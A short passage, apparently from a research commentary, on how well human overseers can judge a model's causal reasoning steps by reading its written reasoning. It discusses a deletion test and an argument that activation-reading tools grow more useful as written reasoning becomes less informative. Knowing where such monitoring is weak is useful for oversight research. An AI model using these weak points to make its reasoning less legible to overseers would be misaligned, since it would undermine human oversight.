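The test is a little unfair because the original problem also gave the distance, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the earlier sentence. The models also solved every problem, so participants were not looking for the cause of a mistake. Still, an overseer who reads a model's reasoning to find out which step led to which would make the same kind of error.

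Denamganaï argues that a tool that reads activations can do better than a person reading the conversation only on questions the conversation doesn't answer. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, it will leave more of these questions unanswered, and overseers will have more reason to use such tools. But they will also have less text to check the tools' output against.
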